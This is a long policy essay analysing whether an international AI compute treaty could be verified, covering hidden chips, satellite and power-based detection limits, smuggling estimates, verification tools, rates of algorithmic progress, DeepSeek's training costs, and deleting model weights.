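Chatham House recommends layering compute thresholds, limits on who can run which queries and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. This is an argument against relying on one unit. Arms treaties offer a precedent for using several, since New START had three separate limits, covering launchers as well as warheads.

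Extra layers help most when a cheater has to defeat each one separately. A government with an even chance of evading each of three independent controls would have a one in eight chance of evading all three. But a government with a secret data center could train a model above the threshold and run any query without renting from a cloud company. That one violation would defeat all three layers, so the system would still depend on finding the chips.

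### Imperfect counts in nuclear treaties

In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, gives another reason to doubt the comparison with uranium. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can use physics to define in advance what amount is significant. Defining a significant amount of compute for dangerous AI is much harder, because data, training methods and model design also matter. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly describes AI's strategic value as "continuous, not binary."

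This objection is strong against a rule meant to keep anyone from crossing a dangerous line, such as MIRI's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a number MIRI admits is a gamble. It has less force against a treaty that reduces what rivals already have. The two governments that signed START I negotiated its limit of 6,000 warheads as a number each could accept for itself and the other side. Governments could negotiate a limit on chips the same way, without knowing how many are dangerous.

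Nuclear negotiators did not insist on a unit that matched the threat either. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The pledge would not limit warheads, and its rules would be awkward to apply to China's empty silos. Lewis accepts these flaws because the count can be checked by satellite and the pledge would allow more time for talks.

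An imperfect unit can therefore be worth having, but launchers have an advantage over chips. A country needs a missile or bomber to deliver a warhead to another continent, and each can carry only so much weight. Limiting launchers therefore caps the size of an attack, even if multiple warheads make that cap high. A limit on large clusters doesn't cap the harm that small models could do, though it works better for frontier models, which still take enormous clusters to train. Even for frontier models, the cap can rise, because better software lets the same chips do more after inspectors have counted them.

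## Can enough of the chips be found?

Supporters and skeptics of a chip treaty can agree that inspectors can count the chips in a declared data center. They disagree about unmonitored compute, the AI chips outside an agreement's inventory, which some writers call dark compute. A ceiling can still work with some unmonitored chips. But the tolerable amount is an absolute number rather than a share of the world's chips, because a training run needs the same amount of computation however many other chips exist.

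### What a small remainder could do

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. If inspectors tracked 98.5 percent of the 20 million, the share often quoted for Plan A, they would miss 300,000. At half of the H100's 8-bit speed, those chips could perform in one year:

*300,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP*

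That is about 19 times the largest known training runs of 2025 and more than 9,000 times the MIRI draft's maximum. With slower 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed, the total would still be over seven times the largest runs. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center in June 2025 had the computing power of 300,000 H100s.

As the stock of chips grows, the same hidden percentage amounts to more chips every year. If the stock has grown 2.6 times a year since the end of 2025, it is now about 48 million H100-equivalents, or about 36 million if Epoch's lower January total is the right starting point. 1.5 percent of the higher figure is 720,000. To keep the hidden number down to 300,000, inspectors would now have to track 99.4 percent of the stock.

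A cheating government would probably split these chips among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Sixty such sites would hold 300,000 chips. Nobody has yet trained a model near frontier scale on scattered hardware, but a treaty meant to last ten years has to allow for the possibility.

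Plan A accepts a remainder of this size because the rest of the world would have far more computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and the agreement is meant to have achieved its purpose by then. In one branch of the plan's scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has 200 million, and the legal projects stay far ahead because they have so many more chips.

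This reasoning works for a treaty that lets the declared stock grow, but much less well for one that reduces it. If governments cut the declared stock from 20 million chips to 2 million, 300,000 hidden chips would go from 1.5 percent of the legal total to 15 percent. Nuclear disarmament has the same difficulty, because fifty hidden warheads hardly matter when each side has 6,000 but matter enormously when each side is supposed to have none.

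Even if the first cut is only ten percent, China could hide more chips than it gives up. Epoch AI puts China's share of AI computing power at about 10 percent, which would be 2 million of the world's 20 million chips, so China's cut would be 200,000. At the upper end of Plan A's estimate, China could divert 1.4 percent of the world's stock, or 280,000 chips.

### How visible a site is

The MIRI drafters give little explanation for their judgments about which sites inspectors could find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the physical reasons. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually what makes a data center recognizable from above.

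| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | MIRI drafters' view of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Like the next row, on a far larger scale | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Possibly quite difficult |

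A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The rooftop equipment on a site with 1,000 chips could be mistaken for a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

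Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10,000-chip limit is based on this one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records also help find large sites but not small ones. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought it was probably too low. Inspectors could visit all of them. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a site with 100 chips. If analysts wrongly flagged only one percent of a million such businesses,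 they would have 10,000 extra buildings to check.

These limits are really limits in megawatts. If chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold over 40,000 in five years and could still look the same from the air.

The evidence so far covers sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The staged declaration in the MIRI commentary would cover smaller sites in its later stages, so those stages would depend mainly on paperwork and on people willing to talk.

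Koopmanschap and Barten think that as the permitted size of a site falls, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden chips. Inspectors can keep watching the chips they know about, and in the worst case a government can cut the power to a declared site or stop production at the few factories that make new chips. Tracking every new chip from the factory would also make the search easier. If every new chip goes straight into the inventory, the hidden stock can't grow after the treaty begins, and it wears out and falls behind newer hardware within several years. The dangerous period is the start of the treaty and any time a government spent preparing before it signed.

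### What the sales records show

Researchers can use records to find chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent of the stock, more than three times what Plan A's figure allows.

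In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by about the same amount, 1 million H100-equivalents, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category. Treaty inspectors would have serial numbers and shipping documents instead of company accounts, so they should make fewer such mistakes. They would still need a total accurate to within one or two percent for "98.5 percent tracked" to be meaningful.

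The records are least complete for China, whose chips the United States would most want to count. Epoch AI estimated that its list of individual clusters covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster computing power in early 2025, but only about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, at least on paper specifications. American inspectors would have to start from Chinese factory records to count Huawei's chips.

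Smuggling provides the best evidence of how many chips a government can lose track of. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, most of them in two alleged schemes. Epoch discounted this figure for allegations that may be false, then scaled it up for undetected schemes. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the trade, with 25 percent as the central guess. This gave 530,000. The second method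 multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each one sold, and gave 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about what reporters didn't see. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. As part of its evidence, CNAS (2025) counted 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were honest about their supplies. Customs data also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

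A treaty might still count smuggled chips. Reselling them is legal inside China, so the Chinese government could find many of the owners and declare what they have, if it wanted to. American enforcement was also far weaker in those years than it would be under a treaty that tracked each chip from the factory. But smuggled chips are the easiest for a government to leave out of its declaration, because the other side has no sales records to check it against. Epoch's interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, and until it is narrowed, Washington could not tell an honest Chinese declaration from one that left out several hundred thousand chips.

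### Which checks already exist

Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a capable state. They would build an inventory by tracking chips through the supply chain rather than rely on hunting for secret data centers. They think countries could verify many agreements soon if they gave inspectors enough access. Most of the mechanisms that would reduce the need for access still require years of research.

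| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips exist and stay where they are | Available now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Hidden sites, and misuse of declared ones | Available now |
| Satellite images | Undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts | Available now |
| Chips report their own location | Declared chips have not moved | Needs more secure chips |
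| A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip | What the chip is computing | One version might take under two years to design and test, before fitting |
| Inspectors rerun samples of declared work | The owner's logs are accurate | Needs a data center that both sides trust |

To report its location, a chip would sign a message with a secret key and send it to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers the server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it. The scheme fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. It would also mostly help with chips already in the inventory, since a chip that a government hid before the treaty began would never be asked to report.

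Inspectors also have to account for what declared chips do. Under the approach that Scher and Thiergart describe, an operator logs all its work, inspectors verify parts of the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, even one percent of unexplained time over a year amounts to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speeds used above, which is thirty times the MIRI draft's maximum. That error would be tolerable under a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

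Harack and coauthors give a similar timetable. They judge that countries could not verify rules about data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Countries would need to install special verification hardware in data centers and build a mutually verified data center for sensitive calculations. This conclusion deserves some weight because it assumes pessimistic conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training that works almost as well across many small sites as in one large site.

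AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that there is no reason to wait. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Inspectors would catch much that no sensor could. But each government would also learn nearly everything the other's companies know, and the inspections would cover only the companies that inspectors have been told about. Inspectors would discover a secret project elsewhere only if they noticed missing staff or chips, or if somebody informed on it.

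### What inspectors learn besides the count

The amount of access a rival will tolerate therefore matters as much as what the instruments can do. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to be confident that its rival is complying, but whatever it sees may also help it in a later war or crisis. The two sides can agree only if each can safely give the other as much access as it needs. The problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

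Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two properties of a technology that affect how often this happens: distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and integration, or how deeply the technology is built into the ordinary economy. Missile silos are easy to distinguish and poorly integrated, since they have no civilian use and no business depends on them. Biotechnology is hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and an inspector who checks a vaccine plant for weapons may see valuable trade secrets.

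Daley places frontier computing between the two. A large cluster is a conspicuous industrial plant, much like a silo field, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve ordinary customers, train a new model and analyze intelligence, and an observer can't tell from the building which of these it is doing. A strict application of Vaynman and Volpe's two properties puts AI clusters closer to the fermenter than to the silo, and they become more like the fermenter as more of the economy depends on them.

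That is an argument for counting chips and monitoring their use as little as possible. An inspector can read a serial number without learning what the chip computes. But searching for hidden chips would lose some of this advantage, because inspectors would need the right to visit places where a government says it has none. Military bases and intelligence agencies would be among the main places to search, and they are the ones both governments least want to open.

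Better instruments do not necessarily help. Sensors and automated analysis can replace some visits, but Daley warns that the same analysis can extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when a government handed it over. A record of chip failures, for example, might show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival can also store the data and study it years later with better AI. A cautious government will therefore share less, which will leave its rival less certain about compliance. The rival will then ask for more access, and the government will become more cautious.

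One somewhat encouraging precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Harack and coauthors say new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible. Daley's remedy for leakage is to let the inspected side check exactly what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but whether the method would hold up against a hostile state is, as Daley says, conjecture.

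### A trial inventory

Much of this disagreement concerns quantities that governments could measure. Before they negotiate a limit, they could hold a joint trial in a few regions that contain data centers of many sizes. Owners would declare their clusters, and a separate team would search for clusters without seeing the declarations. The overlap gives an estimate of what both missed:

*estimated total = clusters declared × clusters found ÷ clusters on both lists*

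Suppose owners declare 900 clusters and the team finds 500, of which 475, or 95%, are on the owners' list. If the list also covers 95% of all clusters, the total is about 947. Owners therefore left out about 47, of which the team found 25 and about 22 remain unknown. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. The method assumes that undeclared clusters are as easy to find as declared ones, which would be true if owners left some out through carelessness but not if a government was hiding them.

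For that case, each side could secretly set aside some clusters and challenge the other to find them. If inspectors found 29 out of 29, they could be 95 percent confident that they would find at least nine in ten clusters of that kind. Even then, a government that hid 300,000 H100-equivalents and lost nine-tenths of them would keep 30,000, enough to complete a training run nearly twice as large as the biggest of 2025 in a year.

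The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent for testing before agreeing when it spent two decades on methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. Scientific results alone would not end the argument. In the test-ban debates, opponents seized on a real technique for muffling underground explosions and assumed conditions that made it look as easy as possible, while supporters stressed how hard it was to carry out. A measured error rate would at least limit how far each side could stretch its assumptions.

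Testing clusters of about 1,000 chips would be the most informative, because the MIRI drafters are unsure about that size and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the usual signs to fade there. If inspectors reliably found clusters of that size even when the other side had hidden them, a cut in the number of chips would be worth negotiating. If they missed most clusters below 10,000 chips, governments could still limit the largest data centers, but a ten percent cut in a country's total would be smaller than the error in the count.

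## How quickly do better algorithms undo a compute limit?

Even if inspectors find every chip, better algorithms will let developers do more with those chips each year. How long a compute limit stays effective therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which current estimates put at about 1.6-fold to tenfold a year.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually fix a level of performance and measure how much less compute newer models need to reach it. If a 2022 model took 9 × 10²² FLOP to reach some score and a 2024 model took 10²², methods improved ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

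The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Because few of these models reached exactly the same loss, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its date:

*loss = A ÷ (parameters × e^(a × years))^α + B ÷ (tokens × e^(b × years))^β*

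A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. As methods improve, each parameter becomes more useful at a yearly rate a, and each token at a yearly rate b. Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, so compute efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

On this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which later writers usually round to three. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, alone gave a 7.2-fold gain (3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The paper also extrapolated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but warned that its data did not directly show a gain that large.

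The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this could bias the result in either direction. If companies with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. If better methods let companies use less data, the formula overstates the methods' effect. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year could be estimated as 16.5 percent or 93 percent.

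Controlled experiments have also found that extra data lowers loss much faster than the 2024 fit implies. Taken at face value, this would mean the estimated rate is about nine times too high, and should be roughly 12 percent a year rather than 2.7-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways.

### Estimates since 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They first needed to know how much capability compute buys when methods stay the same. For this they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained with one recipe. They credited the rest of the improvement to better methods and data:

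*yearly gain = e^(capability gained per year at fixed compute ÷ capability gained per unit of log compute) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6*

The ratio appears in an exponent, so small errors in it have large effects. The central estimates for the three Llama generations were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range was 1 to 50.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizons to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. The estimate includes some gains from post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training), but it relies on only two model families to measure the effect of compute.

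Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and Rosetta Stone papers, now thinks the true rate is higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls the evidence behind published estimates "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. One direct comparison gives a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b doing much better than GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test after about the same amount of training compute.

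The lowest recent estimate is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given score 1.57-fold a year. It comes from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained combinations of them from scratch, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Over the six years, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains, so some of the improvements overlap. The experiment left out post-training, synthetic data and improvements that only help larger models.

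Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of efficiency growth to get 2.5-fold a year. The main estimate measures the fall in compute needed to run a model of a given ability, whereas most of the others concern training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that well-known figures of three- to fourfold a year agree partly by coincidence, because they mix these two kinds of efficiency. Under a treaty, more efficient training weakens a compute threshold, while more efficient inference lets a capped stock of chips run more copies of a model.

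| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four, mainly inference | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
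| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Patel and Han's narrow range reflects only the noise in their own small runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. Threefold a year is still a reasonable figure for a worked example, but anyone basing a treaty on it should also check what happens at 1.57 and at ten.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

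In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed newer features from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested made the modern model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Even with generous published estimates for improvements they could not test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

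They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If that trend continued up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assign to a notable 2023 model, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would cut the compute needed 352-fold. Balancing model size and data better would cut it another 3.7-fold. Including smaller improvements, the total reduction would be 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for gains that multiply.

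The experiments are good evidence that some improvements help large models more than small ones. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the researchers extended the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The estimate of the total gain was about twice as high in an earlier version of the paper.

If the finding holds, past rates are a poor guide to progress under a fixed compute limit. Part of the measured gain came from developers using more compute each year, which increased the transformer's advantage without any new invention, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. In their example, a series of ever-larger transformers gains 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs but nothing compared with ordinary transformers. Developers who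 trained at 10²⁴ FLOP every year would already have the transformer's full benefit at that scale and could improve only by finding something new.

However, Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Patel and Han found large gains from data with compute held constant, although they suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

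### How long a cut lasts

If methods improve at a steady rate, the time they take to undo a cut is:

*years = ln(factor by which compute falls) ÷ ln(yearly gain)*

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, better algorithms undo a halving of compute in about 0.63 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 0.69 ÷ 1.10). The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest central estimates above.

| | 1.57-fold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
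|---|---|---|---|
| A ten percent cut is undone in | 85 days | 35 days | 17 days |
| A halving is undone in | 18 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| A tenfold cut is undone in | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| A 16-chip line must fall to one chip in | 6.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| After five years, a 10²⁴ limit admits what once took | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |

At the middle rate of algorithmic progress, a compute limit that excludes DeepSeek-R1 today would in five years allow models equivalent to one trained today with about half the compute of the largest training run of 2025. At the highest rate, it would allow the equivalent of 200 times the compute of that run. At the lowest rate, better algorithms would take about as long to undo a tenfold cut in compute as SALT I lasted.

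Negotiators could lower the limits to keep up, but they could not do so for long. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² after about four years, the level at which the draft now only requires approval. The limit on unmonitored clusters would reach a single chip even sooner, and inspectors may already struggle to find a hundred chips. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, a similar one took only about 1,000 in 2024, so monitoring has to expand over time or start out very broad.

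If the stock of chips also keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that growth and better algorithms would together take 19 days to make up for a ten percent cut.

Still, a limit that erodes can slow progress considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If better methods add a threefold gain each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A freeze on training compute would leave only the threefold gain, or about 40 percent of the original pace on a logarithmic scale. That share would be about 22 percent at the lowest rate of gains from methods and 59 percent at the highest. These figures assume that the freeze has no effect on the search for better methods.

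### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a well-known example of training a capable model with relatively little compute. According to its technical report, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which it priced at $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million in total. The reported hours match the compute estimate if the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed.

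The $5.6 million covered only the official training of V3. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excluded salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. The figure is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run with a known method, but a poor guide to the cost of developing that method.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months earlier, took about six times as much training compute as V3. If V3 had been only as good as the original GPT-4, the gain would be 2.8-fold a year, almost exactly the rate in the 2024 estimate. V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, so the real gain was larger, but explaining it does not require an extraordinary breakthrough.

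It is harder to say how much of the gain came from algorithms in the narrow sense. DeepSeek did change the design, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) lists its new attention mechanism among the bigger architectural changes that large laboratories had recently adopted. But V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that the differences between the two designs can explain a gain that large, and attributes much of it to better data and to methods that help more at scale. Ho is also not surprised that R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

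R1's training compute was about four times the maximum in the MIRI draft. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, developers could train an equally good model within the limit 15 months later. They would need about three years at the lowest rate of improvement and seven months at the highest.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, conclude that governments must restrict research as well as training. The restrictions would cover work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Countries would ban this research by law and look for violations partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do it, few enough for governments to keep track of. In an earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*,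 Barnett and Scher (2025) also asked how developers could secure their algorithmic secrets, since a leaked method can make everyone's chips more useful.

Governments could probably identify and interview most of these people, but it would be much harder to find out what they were working on. A new training method can fit in a short document, and research that makes AI cheaper for hospitals may also make it cheaper for everyone else. Small experiments would also be nearly impossible to detect, because at the speeds used earlier, 16 unmonitored H100s could complete the largest run in Patel and Han's study in about 11 minutes.

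Others answer that a compute limit already slows research, because researchers need large experiments to find out what works. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, might have seemed a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a valuable method may look unimpressive in a small test, so limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as to use. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, in which ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

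This argument is more convincing for some limits than for others. A developer who obeys a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP needs only methods that work at 10²⁴, and could test them at that scale with the inspectors' approval. The ban would mainly keep developers from finding methods that help in larger runs. That would make a breakout less productive but do little to stop models below the limit from improving. A cut in the total number of chips should slow research more, because experiments would compete with each other and with paying customers for the remaining chips.

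### When AI does the research

AI-run research weakens the drafters' argument about the small number of experts. A company that could run 100,000 copies of a capable model on five percent of a large data center might have more researchers than the drafters' entire pool of experts, and interviewing its staff might reveal little about what the copies had discovered.

AI systems that do research need chips. Inspectors may be able to check what a data center is computing, whereas they can't monitor a human researcher's thoughts. As AI takes over more research, a limit on chips also becomes a limit on the number of researchers, which strengthens the case for counting chips. But better methods let the same chips run more copies of these systems, and those copies can then look for even better methods.

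Tadepalli models this feedback loop with the number of chips and human researchers held constant. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and efficiency grows faster than the research effort behind it. Tadepalli estimates the second condition from recent yearly growth rates, in logarithmic terms:

*return to research = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07*

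A return above one means that each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, which makes the next doubling of research possible. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of such an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them.

In this model, a freeze on chips would not reliably prevent runaway progress, but lowering the return on efficiency research by about 6 percent would, at the central estimate. That supports the drafters' view that limiting chips is not enough. But the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and the other side expects that need to hold research back.

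Ho takes that bottleneck seriously and is inclined to doubt that a runaway acceleration will happen, but allows that better data might get around the bottleneck. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that AI researchers could improve datasets simply by training on many variations and keeping what works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

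If AI could do most of the research, neither a ban on human research nor a fixed training limit would be enough. Governments would also need to limit the chips that run AI researchers, as the AI Futures Project proposes for American companies, and they would need to know how much research those chips can support.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The most useful experiment would measure how much research slows when researchers have less compute. Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random to avoid the bias in historical data. A large AI company could give similar teams different compute budgets for six months, then test all the methods they found at the same scale. If a team with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements as a team with the full budget, cutting chips would do little to slow the algorithmic progress that undoes the cut. If the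 smaller-budget team found only a tenth as many, the cut's effect would last much longer than the table above suggests.

Researchers also need to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' work at scales closer to 10²⁴ FLOP, with newer data and post-training included. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in the model's predictions about a runaway acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

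Governments could measure more directly how quickly better algorithms weaken a particular limit. Each year, they could have a trusted laboratory train a model with exactly the permitted compute, using the best methods it was allowed, and run the same private tests on the model. The laboratory would also use the previous year's methods to train models with more compute until one matched the new model's score. The ratio between the two amounts of compute would be that year's gain from better algorithms at the scale the treaty regulates. Negotiators could revise the limit every few years if the ratio were close to 1.5, but if it were close to ten, the limit would be out of date before they could finish renegotiating it.

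## Can models and know-how be withdrawn once they exist?

START I removed weapons that already existed. A limit on compute, even one that is tightened as algorithms improve, mostly affects models that nobody has trained yet. To reduce existing capability, governments would have to withdraw finished models, and perhaps the knowledge of how to make them.

Withdrawing a model is much harder than withdrawing a warhead. Rebuilding a dismantled warhead requires fissile material and a specialized plant. A model is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can make another in the time it takes to copy a disk.

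### Counting files

Inspectors could check part of a developer's promise to delete a model. The developer would first give them a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The inspectors could later recalculate the hash from the file on a disk to confirm that it is the declared model, then watch the developer erase the file. They would know that this copy is gone, but not whether an identical one exists elsewhere.

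Nuclear inspectors can partly solve this problem because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place. They can compare what a reactor must have produced with what a government declares, and ask about any difference. Copying a model file uses up nothing, so inspectors would see no shortfall. A developer could also change a few weights, or store them at lower precision, and produce a file with a different hash that behaves almost the same. A treaty that counted files would need a rule for when two files are the same model.

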